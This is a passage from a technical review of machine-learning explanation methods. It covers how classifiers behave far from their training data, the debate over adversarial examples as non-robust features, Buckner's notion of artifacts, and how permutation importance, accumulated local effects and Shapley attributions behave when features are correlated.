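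Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score depends on the squares of the network's last internal values, while the other scores depend on the values themselves, so it eventually exceeds them. For ReLU networks, under a similar condition on rows, they prove that the extra class eventually has the highest score along almost every ray.

When a network predicts a number, its predictions outside the training range depend on the activation function between its layers. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on *x*² between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, a ReLU network continues in a straight line with a slope of about 6, so at *x* = 6 it predicts roughly 27 instead of 36. A network with sigmoid functions, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

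In 14 of 15 trained networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in current language models, the output kept growing on both sides. GELU itself levels off in one direction only, but these networks combined units facing in opposite directions.

### On shifted real inputs, outputs move toward the average

Less extreme inputs tend to have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that network outputs move toward the best constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. This is the one output that would minimize average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a standard classifier, it matches the class frequencies in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%.

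The study covered eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The test sets differed from the training data in ways such as added blur, sketches instead of photographs, or patients from another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple second classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score was the average probability this classifier gave that the test inputs came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The original model's outputs were closer to the best constant on test sets with higher scores.

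This score describes a whole dataset rather than a single input. It measures how easy two sets are to tell apart, which is not the same as distance from the support. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a subset of the training data with one distinctive feature could score high although the network handles it well. For the product reviews, they kept only misclassified examples to amplify the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this dataset is weaker evidence than the others.

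Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers of several networks. A trained layer responds strongly to a few directions, mostly those in which the representations of familiar inputs lie. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so it shrinks as it passes through the later layers. This leaves mostly the bias terms, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set a late layer's representation to zero and calculated the output, it was close to the best constant.

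Digits altered by an adversarial attack, which changes the pixels to push a network toward an error, were an exception. They produced larger representations than ordinary digits and outputs farther from the constant. Another exception occurred in networks that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved the estimates toward the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them away from it, perhaps because the networks treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

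The constant's practical effect depends on the training loss. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier trained for the same task almost never abstained.

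### How both results can hold

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size. Kang and colleagues used images within the normal brightness range, and their mathematical analysis assumes inputs with a length of at most 1. That analysis mostly concerns ReLU networks without bias terms, which show how both results can hold. In such a network, making an input ten times as long makes every score ten times as large. The input's direction also affects the size of the scores, because it determines how much the layers shrink the input.

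Suppose a network retains 1% as much signal from an input in an unfamiliar direction as from one in a familiar direction. At ordinary length, the unfamiliar input produces tiny scores and nearly equal probabilities. If it becomes 1,000 times as long, its scores are ten times those of a familiar input of ordinary length, and the network is almost certain of one class.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results differently, by restricting the claim of divergence to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalization. They argue that probabilities cannot grow without limit. But the theorem proves that a probability still goes to 1, which is very far from the class frequencies. Normalization can prevent this.

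Hein and colleagues measured both effects in the same networks. The table gives the average confidence in the predicted class. For the last column, they searched for a small change to each noise image that would maximize the network's confidence.

| Training images | Test images | Random noise | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 46% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98% | 72% | 100% |
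| Photographs, 10 classes | 95% | 83% | 100% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 75% | 61% | 100% |

Confidence is lower on noise than on test images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but 83% is still far above the constant of 10%. The last column shows that a search can find inputs that produce extreme confidence without being extremely bright.

This difference probably matters for explanations, because a method that averages over many unrealistic inputs may mostly get muted outputs, while a counterfactual search can find the exceptions. But none of these experiments used the inputs an explanation method would query, and Kang and colleagues tested no tabular data, so neither pattern necessarily holds for shuffled rows.

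### When an answer deserves the name artifact

No evidence in the data supports an artifact, so retraining the classifier with another random seed or another method can help detect one. If the accuracy stays the same but the answer at the input in question changes, the training data alone did not determine that answer.

Hein and colleagues trained a second set of networks with an added penalty for confidence on and around noise images. For networks trained on photographs in ten classes, the penalty reduced average confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, while the error rate on test images went from 8.9% to 8.4%. The noise images have no correct class, so the original confidence was an artifact, and the drop came from the researchers' preference rather than from new evidence.

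The clinic example shows why changing the seed may not be enough to reveal an artifact. A decision tree needs only one of the two identical columns. If it breaks ties at random, some seeds produce a classifier that copies the first feature and others one that copies the second, so changing the seed reveals the artifact. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, gives both columns the same weight in every run when it uses the usual penalty on squared weights. The two empty cells then have a probability of exactly one half, and the software's rule for ties determines whether the classifier is "And" or "Or". Every seed gives the same result, even though there are no patients in those cells.

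Agreement between methods can also come from a shared bias. Tree-based methods will all predict that fuel use stops rising beyond the largest ship in the training data. Rocha and colleagues give an example with neural networks trained on a wave pattern that spreads out from a center. An exact rule recovered from the training data determined the answer for 56.3% of the distant inputs, but ensembles of separately trained networks were confidently wrong on those inputs.

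Disagreement between classifiers can also be misleading. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of equally accurate image classifiers often disagreed on ordinary test images, even though the training data contained evidence about such images. At least one network in each disagreeing pair had made a mistake. So comparing classifiers works best for inputs we already have reason to place outside the support.

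An answer that fails the test can still be right. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on |*x*| over an interval that includes zero continues the function almost perfectly outside that interval, because |*x*| consists of two straight lines. A sigmoid network would eventually level off, so the two would disagree far from the data. The ReLU network would be right, as Aguilar and colleagues' network with sine and cosine inputs was.

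### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Agreement between separately trained networks may also mean that they have found a real pattern. This possibility is central to a dispute about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of them exploit patterns that do predict the class, even though they look like artifacts, much like the red square among the iris flowers.

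Their definitions use two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is at least some positive number ρ, so that *f*(*x*) tends to have the same sign as *y*. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

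To find out whether such features exist, the researchers changed each CIFAR-10 training image imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to a new, randomly chosen class, then labeled the image with that class. To a person, the dataset looks mislabeled. A picture of a dog might be labeled "ship", for instance. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for normal training.

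In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. On a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with labels fixed by class.

Ilyas and colleagues also use these features to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. They trained five types of network on altered images with fixed wrong labels. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. This transfer limits the test for artifacts, because an answer that looks absurd can persist after a change of seed or method when the networks rely on the same predictive pattern.

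Critics disputed what the experiment shows. Eric Wallace argued that it was a case of distillation, in which knowledge passes from one network to another. The first network had learned from correct labels, and the altered images encoded what it had learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), members of the original team accepted this description but argued that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. That seems right for the version with fixed wrong labels, where relying on visible features would have lowered the score.

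*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and the paper concludes that it cannot.

Even if we accept the finding in full, the data still don't support the classifier's answer at an adversarial example. The clinic's records give no reason to follow one feature rather than the other when the two conflict. Similarly, a picture that looks like a dog but contains the invisible pattern of a ship combines two predictive features that point to different classes. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the pattern is predictive in ordinary images, but we can't tell from those images whether it should outweigh the visible dog.

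The finding is a reason not to dismiss every strange explanation as an artifact. If a classifier relies on patterns that people cannot see, a faithful explanation has to include them. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce more natural-looking explanations can hide features the model depends on.

### Buckner's third category

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that the choice between real patterns and noise leaves out artifacts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) called for a theory of artifacts in deep learning. Buckner developed the argument later that year in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describing artifacts as "systematic, reproducible patterns in transformed signals" that arise from the interaction of an instrument with the world, such as the change in pitch of a passing train's horn. A listener who doesn't know about the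 Doppler effect might conclude that the horn itself has changed its note, while someone who does can use the shift to measure the train's speed.

Buckner's closest parallel to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps, but it overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. Whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose. In a heartbeat recording, it could help someone time the beats but mislead someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

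Buckner's notion of an artifact is broader than behavior with no evidence behind it, because an artifact can be predictive. A tree's constant prediction far from the data fits both descriptions, since it is reproducible and comes from the method. A non-robust feature may fit only Buckner's, if a network's processing creates it from information in the images. Or it may fit neither and be an ordinary pattern in the data that people can't see, like some of the colors in a bird's plumage.

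Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald examined before *t* fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ only where there are no observations yet, like two classifiers that agree on the support. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a useful preference for features such as green. Neural networks do not share that history, so Buckner sees no guarantee that they prefer the same features, or that the human preference is always better for science.

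To tell artifacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends triangulation, a practice from sociology in which researchers study the same question with several independent methods. A feature that appears in all the results is less likely to be an artifact. But Buckner acknowledges that until researchers know which design choices produce which artifacts, they don't know what to vary. In one case where they did find the cause, they traced the checkerboard patterns in early computer-generated images to the step size in one type of layer and could then reduce them.

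Buckner also called for a classification of non-robust features, and later papers have supplied parts of one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small predictive patterns that are entangled with visible features from predictive patterns that are independent of them and are artifacts of the dataset. "Artifact" has another meaning here, because the pattern is present in the data, perhaps because of how someone collected them. A classifier that uses the pattern therefore has evidence for its predictions, though that evidence may be missing from data collected elsewhere.

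*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are flaws specific to one set of trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that both kinds exist, citing adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that did not transfer to other networks and could not be used to train a working classifier. Retraining with a new seed should usually remove such a bug, but a non-robust feature should remain.

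## Simulations with a known truth: feature importance when features are correlated

With real data, nobody knows what the correct explanation is, so researchers use simulations to measure how badly answers from empty regions distort an explanation. They write the rule that produces the outcomes, train a model on data from that rule, and compare the model's importance scores with the rule. Hooker and Mentch based their case against permutation importance on a simulation of this kind. Their model predicts a number instead of a class, but permuting correlated features still queries it where there is no training data.

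### Ten features with known coefficients

The rule is

*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + 0·*x*₆ + 0.5*x*₇ + 0.8*x*₈ + 1.2*x*₉ + 1.5*x*₁₀ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coefficients are directly comparable. The features are independent except for *x*₁ and *x*₂, which a Gaussian copula links. To produce such a pair, one draws two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation, here 0.9, and replaces each with its percentile. Each feature is still evenly spread on its own, but the pairs crowd along the diagonal of the square, and the corners where one feature is high and the other low stay almost empty.

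Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression, and ranked the features by permutation importance, averaging the ranks over 50 repetitions. When *x*₁ and *x*₂ were independent, all three models ranked the features in the order their coefficients imply. When the correlation was 0.9, the linear regression kept that order, but the forests and networks ranked *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above *x*₉, which has a larger one.

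In the linear case, replacing *x*ⱼ with a shuffled value *x*ⱼ′ from another row changes the prediction by βⱼ(*x*ⱼ′ − *x*ⱼ). The expected square of this change is 2βⱼ²Var(*x*ⱼ), which is also the expected rise in squared error. It doesn't depend on the correlation between features. An evenly spread feature has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance of 0.167. The linear regression is evaluated in the same empty corners as the other models, but it predicts well there because the straight-line relation it learned along the diagonal also holds in the corners.

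More data reduced the overstatement of importance but eliminated it only when the correlation was weak. In another version of the simulation, Hooker and Mentch gave *x*₁ and *x*₂ each a coefficient of 0.8 and varied both the correlation and the number of observations, from 100 to 5,000. With strong correlation, the pair's average rank, counted from the least important feature, never fell below 5, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

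*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the revised version of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) that a journal published in 2021, keeps this simulation and describes a practical consequence. Analysts often shorten a list of features by repeatedly discarding the one with the lowest importance score. If the scores of two near-duplicate features are inflated, analysts may keep both and discard a feature that predicts more.

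### Why forests and networks go wrong differently

A smaller example shows what happens inside a forest. Hooker and Mentch set *y* = *x*₁ plus a little noise, so that *x*₂ has no effect, and again gave the two features a correlation of 0.9. They trained forests on 200 points. The importance of *x*₂ should be zero, but it comes out positive, for the following reason:

1. Take a row near (0.1, 0.1), with an outcome of about 0.1. Shuffling *x*₂ may turn it into (0.1, 0.9), in the top left corner. The right prediction is still 0.1.
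2. Each tree has a leaf that covers this corner. There are hardly any training points in the corner, so the leaf must stretch to the diagonal to contain any.
3. If the leaf stretches down the left edge, it contains points near (0.1, 0.1) and the tree predicts about 0.1. If it stretches along the top edge, it contains points near (0.9, 0.9) and the tree predicts about 0.9.
4. The forest averages its trees. If a third of them have leaves along the top edge, the forest predicts about 0.37, and the squared error at this point rises from almost 0 to 0.07.

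The trees have leaves along the top edge because they often split on *x*₂. On the diagonal, *x*₂ separates low outcomes from high ones almost as well as *x*₁ does, and a forest uses only a random subset of the features for each split. If the training data filled the whole square, a leaf around (0.1, 0.9) would contain only nearby points, and its prediction would be about right.

This explains how an irrelevant feature gets credit but, as Hooker and Mentch acknowledge, not why two equally useful features both gain importance. They attribute that gain to the trees splitting more often on *x*₁ and *x*₂, whose effects add up to a strong combined signal when the two move together. Averaging within leaves normally flattens a forest's predictions near the ends of a feature's range. The extra splits reduce this flattening for *x*₁ and *x*₂ but not for *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, which therefore score lower.

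A simple calculation suggests a further reason why Breiman's original version of the measure inflates importance. It computes the rise in error separately for each tree, using the examples left out of that tree's training sample, and then averages. Suppose the correlation is nearly perfect, and half the trees have learned 2*x*₁ and the other half 2*x*₂. The forest as a whole then correctly predicts *x*₁ + *x*₂, and shuffling *x*₁ raises its error by 0.167, which is the correct importance. But shuffling *x*₁ raises the error of the trees that use it by 0.667 and leaves the others unchanged, so the tree-by-tree average is 0.333, twice the correct value. Hooker and Mentch did find the inflation especially strong for Breiman's version in the simulations with few observations.

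Neural networks have a different problem. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the small example, the standard deviation of the networks' predictions grew sharply away from the diagonal. This variation raises the importance scores even if it cancels out across networks. If the predictions in the corner are right on average but have standard deviation *s*, the squared error there rises by *s*² on average.

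Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show how much this can matter to an analyst who has trained only one network. Their true rule was *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂² plus noise, with two strongly correlated features of nearly equal importance. They drew 100 samples of 200 observations and trained a network on each. All the networks were about as accurate in cross-validation as the noise allowed. The square root of permutation importance averaged 0.47 for *x*₁ and 0.51 for *x*₂, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 under the true rule. But in the most extreme sample the scores were 0.20 and 0.93, and in many others one feature scored far higher than the other.

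Whether such scores are wrong depends on what they are supposed to describe. Hooker and colleagues treat a model's score as an estimate of the score that the true rule would get, and by that standard a positive importance for *x*₂ is an error. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which only summarizes the behavior of a given model. For an audit, the positive score is correct, because the forest's predictions change when *x*₂ changes alone.

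### Measures that keep the model near its data

Several ways of measuring importance avoid evaluating the model where it has no training data. In the table, *f* is the original model and *x* is an original row. The row *x*′ has a shuffled value of feature *j*, while *x*″ has a value drawn from the distribution of feature *j* among cases with the same values of the other features. The model *f*₋ⱼ is trained without feature *j*, and *f*′ is trained on data in which feature *j* is shuffled. Each formula is averaged over the data.

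| Measure | Importance of feature *j* | Extra work for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*′)) − *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) | New predictions only |
| Conditional | *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*″)) − *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) | A model of feature *j* given the others |
| Drop-and-relearn | *L*(*y*, *f*₋ⱼ(*x*)) − *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) | One training run |
| Permute-and-relearn | *L*(*y*, *f*′(*x*)) − *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) | One training run |

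Permute-and-relearn is similar to dropping a feature, but it gives both models the same number of inputs, which makes their errors easier to compare statistically. The comparison can still mislead, because adding a column of pure noise can improve a model's predictions when the signal is weak. Hooker and colleagues therefore consider it ideal to redraw the feature conditionally and then train a new model, though this takes more work than either step alone.

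Hooker and Mentch proved that, for linear models, the conditional and relearning measures all estimate essentially the same quantity, apart from a factor of 2 for drop-and-relearn. Each depends on the part of feature *j* that can't be predicted from the other features. For two normally distributed features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional importance is 2β²(1 − ρ²), compared with 2β² for ordinary shuffling. At ρ = 0.9, the conditional importance is 19% of the shuffling importance. The published version extends the result to other models under squared error.

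The two measures also give different rankings on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by Breiman's measure but quite low by permute-and-relearn. An analyst selecting features by the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year. Temperature probably ranked low by permute-and-relearn because the data also include the "feels like" temperature, so a retrained forest loses little accuracy when the actual temperature is permuted.

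The extra work can be a serious obstacle. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, note that a common form of conditional permutation for forests works for up to about 500 observations but becomes impractical for larger datasets. Retraining takes too much computation when there are thousands of features, as in gene studies. They propose a test of whether the ordinary scores need replacing, which takes less computation. For each shuffled row, the test computes the average distance to the training points that share a leaf with it. It then compares these distances with those from shuffling a random column, independent of everything else, that the analyst added before training.

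In one simulation, two features are the sine and cosine of a random angle, so all the data lie on a circle. Their correlation is zero, but shuffling one feature moves most rows off the circle. The forest's permutation scores for both features were well above their conditional scores, and the test detected the problem, which a check of correlations would have missed. The test fails when there are many features, because all distances become similar. It already performed poorly with far fewer than thousands of features.

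### A retest with a different truth

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with 2,000 observations and 50 repetitions, and compared ordinary shuffling with two restricted forms. Their main method changes feature *j* as follows:

1. Replace every value in the dataset with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the transformed feature *j* from the others with a flexible regression, and record the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted values.
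3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale by percentile.

The method shuffles only the part of the feature that the other features don't predict, and its last step keeps every value within the observed range. In the simulation, a row with *x*₁ and *x*₂ both near 0.1 might get a new *x*₁ of 0.05 or 0.2, but hardly ever 0.9. The paper proves that if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another, the altered rows follow the same distribution as the real ones.

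The simulation is a favorable test of this method because a Gaussian copula generated the features. The method would not help on Foote and Krizanc's circle. For any value of the cosine, the sine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the regression in step 2 cannot predict the sine from the cosine. The residual is then the whole feature, and step 3 is the same as ordinary shuffling.

With ordinary shuffling and a correlation of 0.9, the forest's scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ rose above their values in the independent case, as in the original study. The network's scores hardly changed, whereas in the original study the networks' scores for the pair were also too high. The reason for this difference is unclear. The two teams used different software, and a network's predictions in the corners without training data depend on details of its training, so the original result for networks may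 not apply to networks trained in another way.

The two papers also define the true importance differently when they measure error. Hooker and Mentch use the coefficients, which make *x*₁ and *x*₂ as important as *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅. Borgonovo and colleagues use the conditional importance of the true rule, which they estimate at 0.033 for *x*₁ and *x*₂ and 0.176 for the other three. The exact value for those three is still 0.167, because they remain independent of all the other features. By this measure, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are less important even than *x*₇ (0.044), whose coefficient is only half as large as theirs.

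Restricted shuffling brought the scores of the linear model and the network close to 0.033, while the forest's scores varied more. The linear model's predictions in the empty corners were already right, so its score fell from about 0.167 only because restricted shuffling measures something different. Ordinary shuffling of the true rule measures how much the outcome varies when *x*₁ varies alone, while conditional importance measures how much *x*₁ adds for someone who already knows *x*₂. For the forest, restricting the shuffling also removes an error, and the new score doesn't show how much of the drop is due to each change.

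In the clinic example, each feature determines the other, so redrawing one conditionally on the other never changes a row. Both features therefore have zero conditional importance for all four classifiers, including the two that rely entirely on one feature. Drop-and-relearn also gives zero, because the remaining column is enough to classify every patient. These results correctly show that the clinic could do without one of the columns, but they don't show which column a classifier uses.

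Zhu and Apley consider such underestimates as worrying as extrapolation. Suppose a model adds *x*₁, *x*₂ and half of *x*₃, all with variance 1, and the first two have a correlation of 0.9. The conditional importance is then 0.38 for *x*₁ and 0.5 for *x*₃, although *x*₁ has twice the coefficient. In one of Foote and Krizanc's simulations, the outcome is the sum of eight features, so all eight have the same coefficient. Six of them form two correlated groups of three, and the other two are independent. For the forest, ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent features last, while conditional shuffling ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as the truth and conclude that the ordinary scores are inflated, but neither ranking matches the equal coefficients.

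The choice of importance measure should depend on its use. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test needs to know what the test adds to the information it already has. Conditional importance and drop-and-relearn importance both measure this. An engineer who can adjust one setting while holding the others fixed needs to know the effect of that change. But if the settings always moved together in the past, the data contain little evidence about this effect.

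### The Boston housing data

Borgonovo and colleagues also examined a well-known dataset with 13 features and 506 observations of house values in and around Boston, in thousands of dollars. Their most accurate model was a linear regression with interactions, which includes products of pairs of features as well as the features themselves. It explained 92% of the variance in the test data, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest.

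Ordinary shuffling ranked ZN, the share of land zoned for large residential lots, as the most important feature for the regression, with a score of about 220. This score is implausibly high. Even if ZN completely determined the house values and the model had learned this perfectly, shuffling ZN would raise the mean squared error by only 169, twice the variance of the house values. With restricted shuffling, ZN's score fell to 0.72, and the tax rate (TAX) and access to highways (RAD) became the most important features.

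The size of that fall depends on the method, though. The paper's other restricted method, which uses knockoffs (artificial copies of the features built to preserve the dependence between them), gave ZN a score of 54. Under a Gaussian copula, the two methods should agree for a model that predicts perfectly, so the gap suggests that the copula describes these data poorly or that the methods estimate it badly. Both results suggest that 220 is far too high, but neither establishes the right value.

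The Shapley attributions for single houses were even stranger. House 63 was worth 8.8 and the regression predicted 6.0, but TAX received an attribution of 448. Attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is about −17 here, so the other features together must have received roughly −465. For one of the unrealistic queries behind these numbers, the regression predicted about −1,000, or minus a million dollars.

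Large coefficients that cancel on real data can produce such predictions. Suppose two features *a* and *b* are always equal and a model predicts 50*a* − 49*b*. When both are 10, the model predicts 10, which is reasonable. If a query lowers *b* to 2 and leaves *a* at 10, the model predicts 402. Products of correlated features give a model many terms that can cancel in this way. Linear regression avoided this problem in the ten-feature simulation because the model had the correct form and 2,000 observations with little noise were enough to determine its coefficients.

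The forest's importance scores changed much less when the shuffling was restricted. The forest can't predict a value outside the range of house values in the training data, which limits how much any query can distort the scores. The evidence on the network is mixed. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the overall impact of extrapolation on it as low, and RAD and TAX remained its most important features. But the score for RAD was about 300% higher with ordinary shuffling than with their main restricted method, and part of that difference may arise because the two methods measure different things.

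So the model with the highest test accuracy had the least reliable explanations. It was also the easiest of the three to read, because an analyst can write down a linear regression's formula and calculate its predictions by hand. But an analyst who summarizes the formula by evaluating it at houses that don't exist can still be misled.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

An importance score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For that, analysts often use the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 and which Kasahara and colleagues adapted to the speeds of ships. With *N* rows of data, its value at *v* is

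PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* set to *v*).

Setting *x*₁ to 0.9 in every row creates the same unrealistic combinations as shuffling. In their small example, Hooker and Mentch drew a separate curve for each row. The curves followed the true relationship where there were data and departed from it elsewhere. The curves for forests made it look as if *x*₂ had an effect, and those for networks varied widely from one fit to another.

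Averaging only the realistic part of each curve creates another error. When *x*₁ is high, the only rows left also have a high *x*₂. So if *x*₂ raises the outcome and *x*₁ has no effect, the average still rises with *x*₁.

Accumulated local effects, which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid both problems by averaging small changes instead of predictions. The method divides the range of feature *j* into intervals with endpoints *z*₀, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. For each row in interval *k*, it moves the feature from the lower end to the upper end, keeps the row's other features fixed, and records the change in the prediction. It averages these changes within each interval and adds them up from left to right:

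ALEⱼ(*v*) = Σₖ (1/*n*ₖ) Σᵢ [*f*(*z*ₖ, other features of *x*ᵢ) − *f*(*z*ₖ₋₁, other features of *x*ᵢ)],

where *n*ₖ is the number of rows in interval *k*, and the outer sum runs up to the interval that contains *v*. If *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, every row between 0.1 and 0.2 contributes (0.2 + *x*₂) − (0.1 + *x*₂) = 0.1. The other feature cancels, and no query moves *x*₁ by more than the width of an interval.

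Zhu and Apley turn these curves into importance scores by taking their variance. For a linear model the score is βⱼ²Var(*x*ⱼ), so it agrees with the coefficients and requires no queries far from the data. To include interactions, they join the changes within each interval into many separate curves instead of averaging them, then take the variance across all the curves.

In the simulation with 100 networks, the standard deviation of the new scores across samples was 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.13 and 0.19 for the permutation scores. Another simulation used 10,000 observations of four features, with *x*₂ and *x*₃ strongly correlated. Under the rule, *x*₁ and *x*₂ were equally important because they interacted, and *x*₃ was less important. A network, a forest and a set of boosted trees (trees trained one after another to correct the remaining errors) each explained about 97% of the variance.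 Permutation importance gave the right order for the network, but it placed *x*₃ above *x*₂ for the forest. For all three models, the new scores gave *x*₁ and *x*₂ similar values, well above that of *x*₃. They took at most about 3 seconds per feature, while Shapley scores took 12 to 40 minutes.

In the retest by Borgonovo and colleagues, importance scores based on the same kind of small steps did less well, but these scores differed from Zhu and Apley's. One averages the squared changes within the intervals without first adding up the changes. Halving the width of the intervals roughly halves the changes in a smooth function, which cuts the score to about a quarter. Both its values and its ranking were far from the conditional truth. Another score divides each change by the width of the interval, which removes most of this dependence on the grid. It gave *x*₁ and *x*₂ the same importance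 as *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅. This contradicts the retest's conditional standard but matches the coefficients, as Zhu and Apley want such a score to do. The retest is therefore a reason for caution about particular ways of turning local effects into a score, but it doesn't refute Zhu and Apley's version.

Small steps are impossible with a yes/no feature, which can only switch between two values. In the clinic's data, changing either feature from 0 to 1 while keeping the other fixed always means querying the classifier in an empty cell.

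## Proofs and comparisons on Shapley attribution: explaining the model or explaining the data

Shapley attribution doesn't need small steps, so an analyst can apply it to the clinic's two yes/no columns. But the analyst must choose between interventional and conditional methods of filling in absent features, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which gives the right explanation.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

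Let *S* be the set of features added so far, and *v*(*S*) the model's average output when only those features are known. With *d* features in total, the attribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

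The interventional version defines *v*(*S*) as E[*f*(*x*_*S*, *X*_*R*)], where *x*_*S* are the known values and *X*_*R* are the remaining values, drawn together from the data. The conditional version defines *v*(*S*) as E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_*S* = *x*_*S*], the average output over cases that share the known values.

Take a model of the clinic's data that returns 0 at (0,0), 1 at (1,1), *a* at (1,0) and *b* at (0,1). The average prediction is 1/2, so the attributions for a patient with (1,1) must add up to 1/2 in both versions. The interventional calculation runs as follows:

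1. If only the first feature is known, the second is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so *v*({1}) = (1 + *a*)/2.
2. If only the second is known, *v*({2}) = (1 + *b*)/2 for the same reason.
3. When the first feature comes first, it raises the average from 1/2 to (1 + *a*)/2, a gain of *a*/2. When it comes second, it raises the average from (1 + *b*)/2 to 1, a gain of (1 − *b*)/2.
4. The mean of the two gains is (1 + *a* − *b*)/4. The second feature gets (1 + *b* − *a*)/4.

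In the conditional version, every patient with a 1 in one column has a 1 in the other, so *v*({1}) and *v*({2}) are both 1. Whichever feature comes first gains 1/2 and the other gains nothing, so each feature averages 1/4. The calculation does not use *a* or *b*.

| Classifier | *a* | *b* | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first feature | 1 | 0 | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
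| Copy the second feature | 0 | 1 | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| "And" | 0 | 0 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| "Or" | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The interventional version distinguishes the two copying classifiers and gives zero to the column that each one ignores. But all four classifiers have zero test error and differ only in cells that contain no patients, so it can do this only by querying those cells. It also doesn't describe those cells fully. "And" and "Or" differ in both of them but get the same attributions, because the attributions depend on *a* and *b* only through the difference *a* − *b*.

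For a model that predicts a number, *a* and *b* can be any numbers. If *a* were 100 and *b* were 0, the attributions would be 25.25 and −24.75, which still add up to 1/2. This can produce large opposite attributions like those for house 63 in the Boston data.

The conditional version avoids the empty cells, but it can credit a column that the model never uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. This is true as a general rule, but the "And" and "Or" rows show that they can agree even when the features are completely dependent.

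### Should an unused feature get zero?

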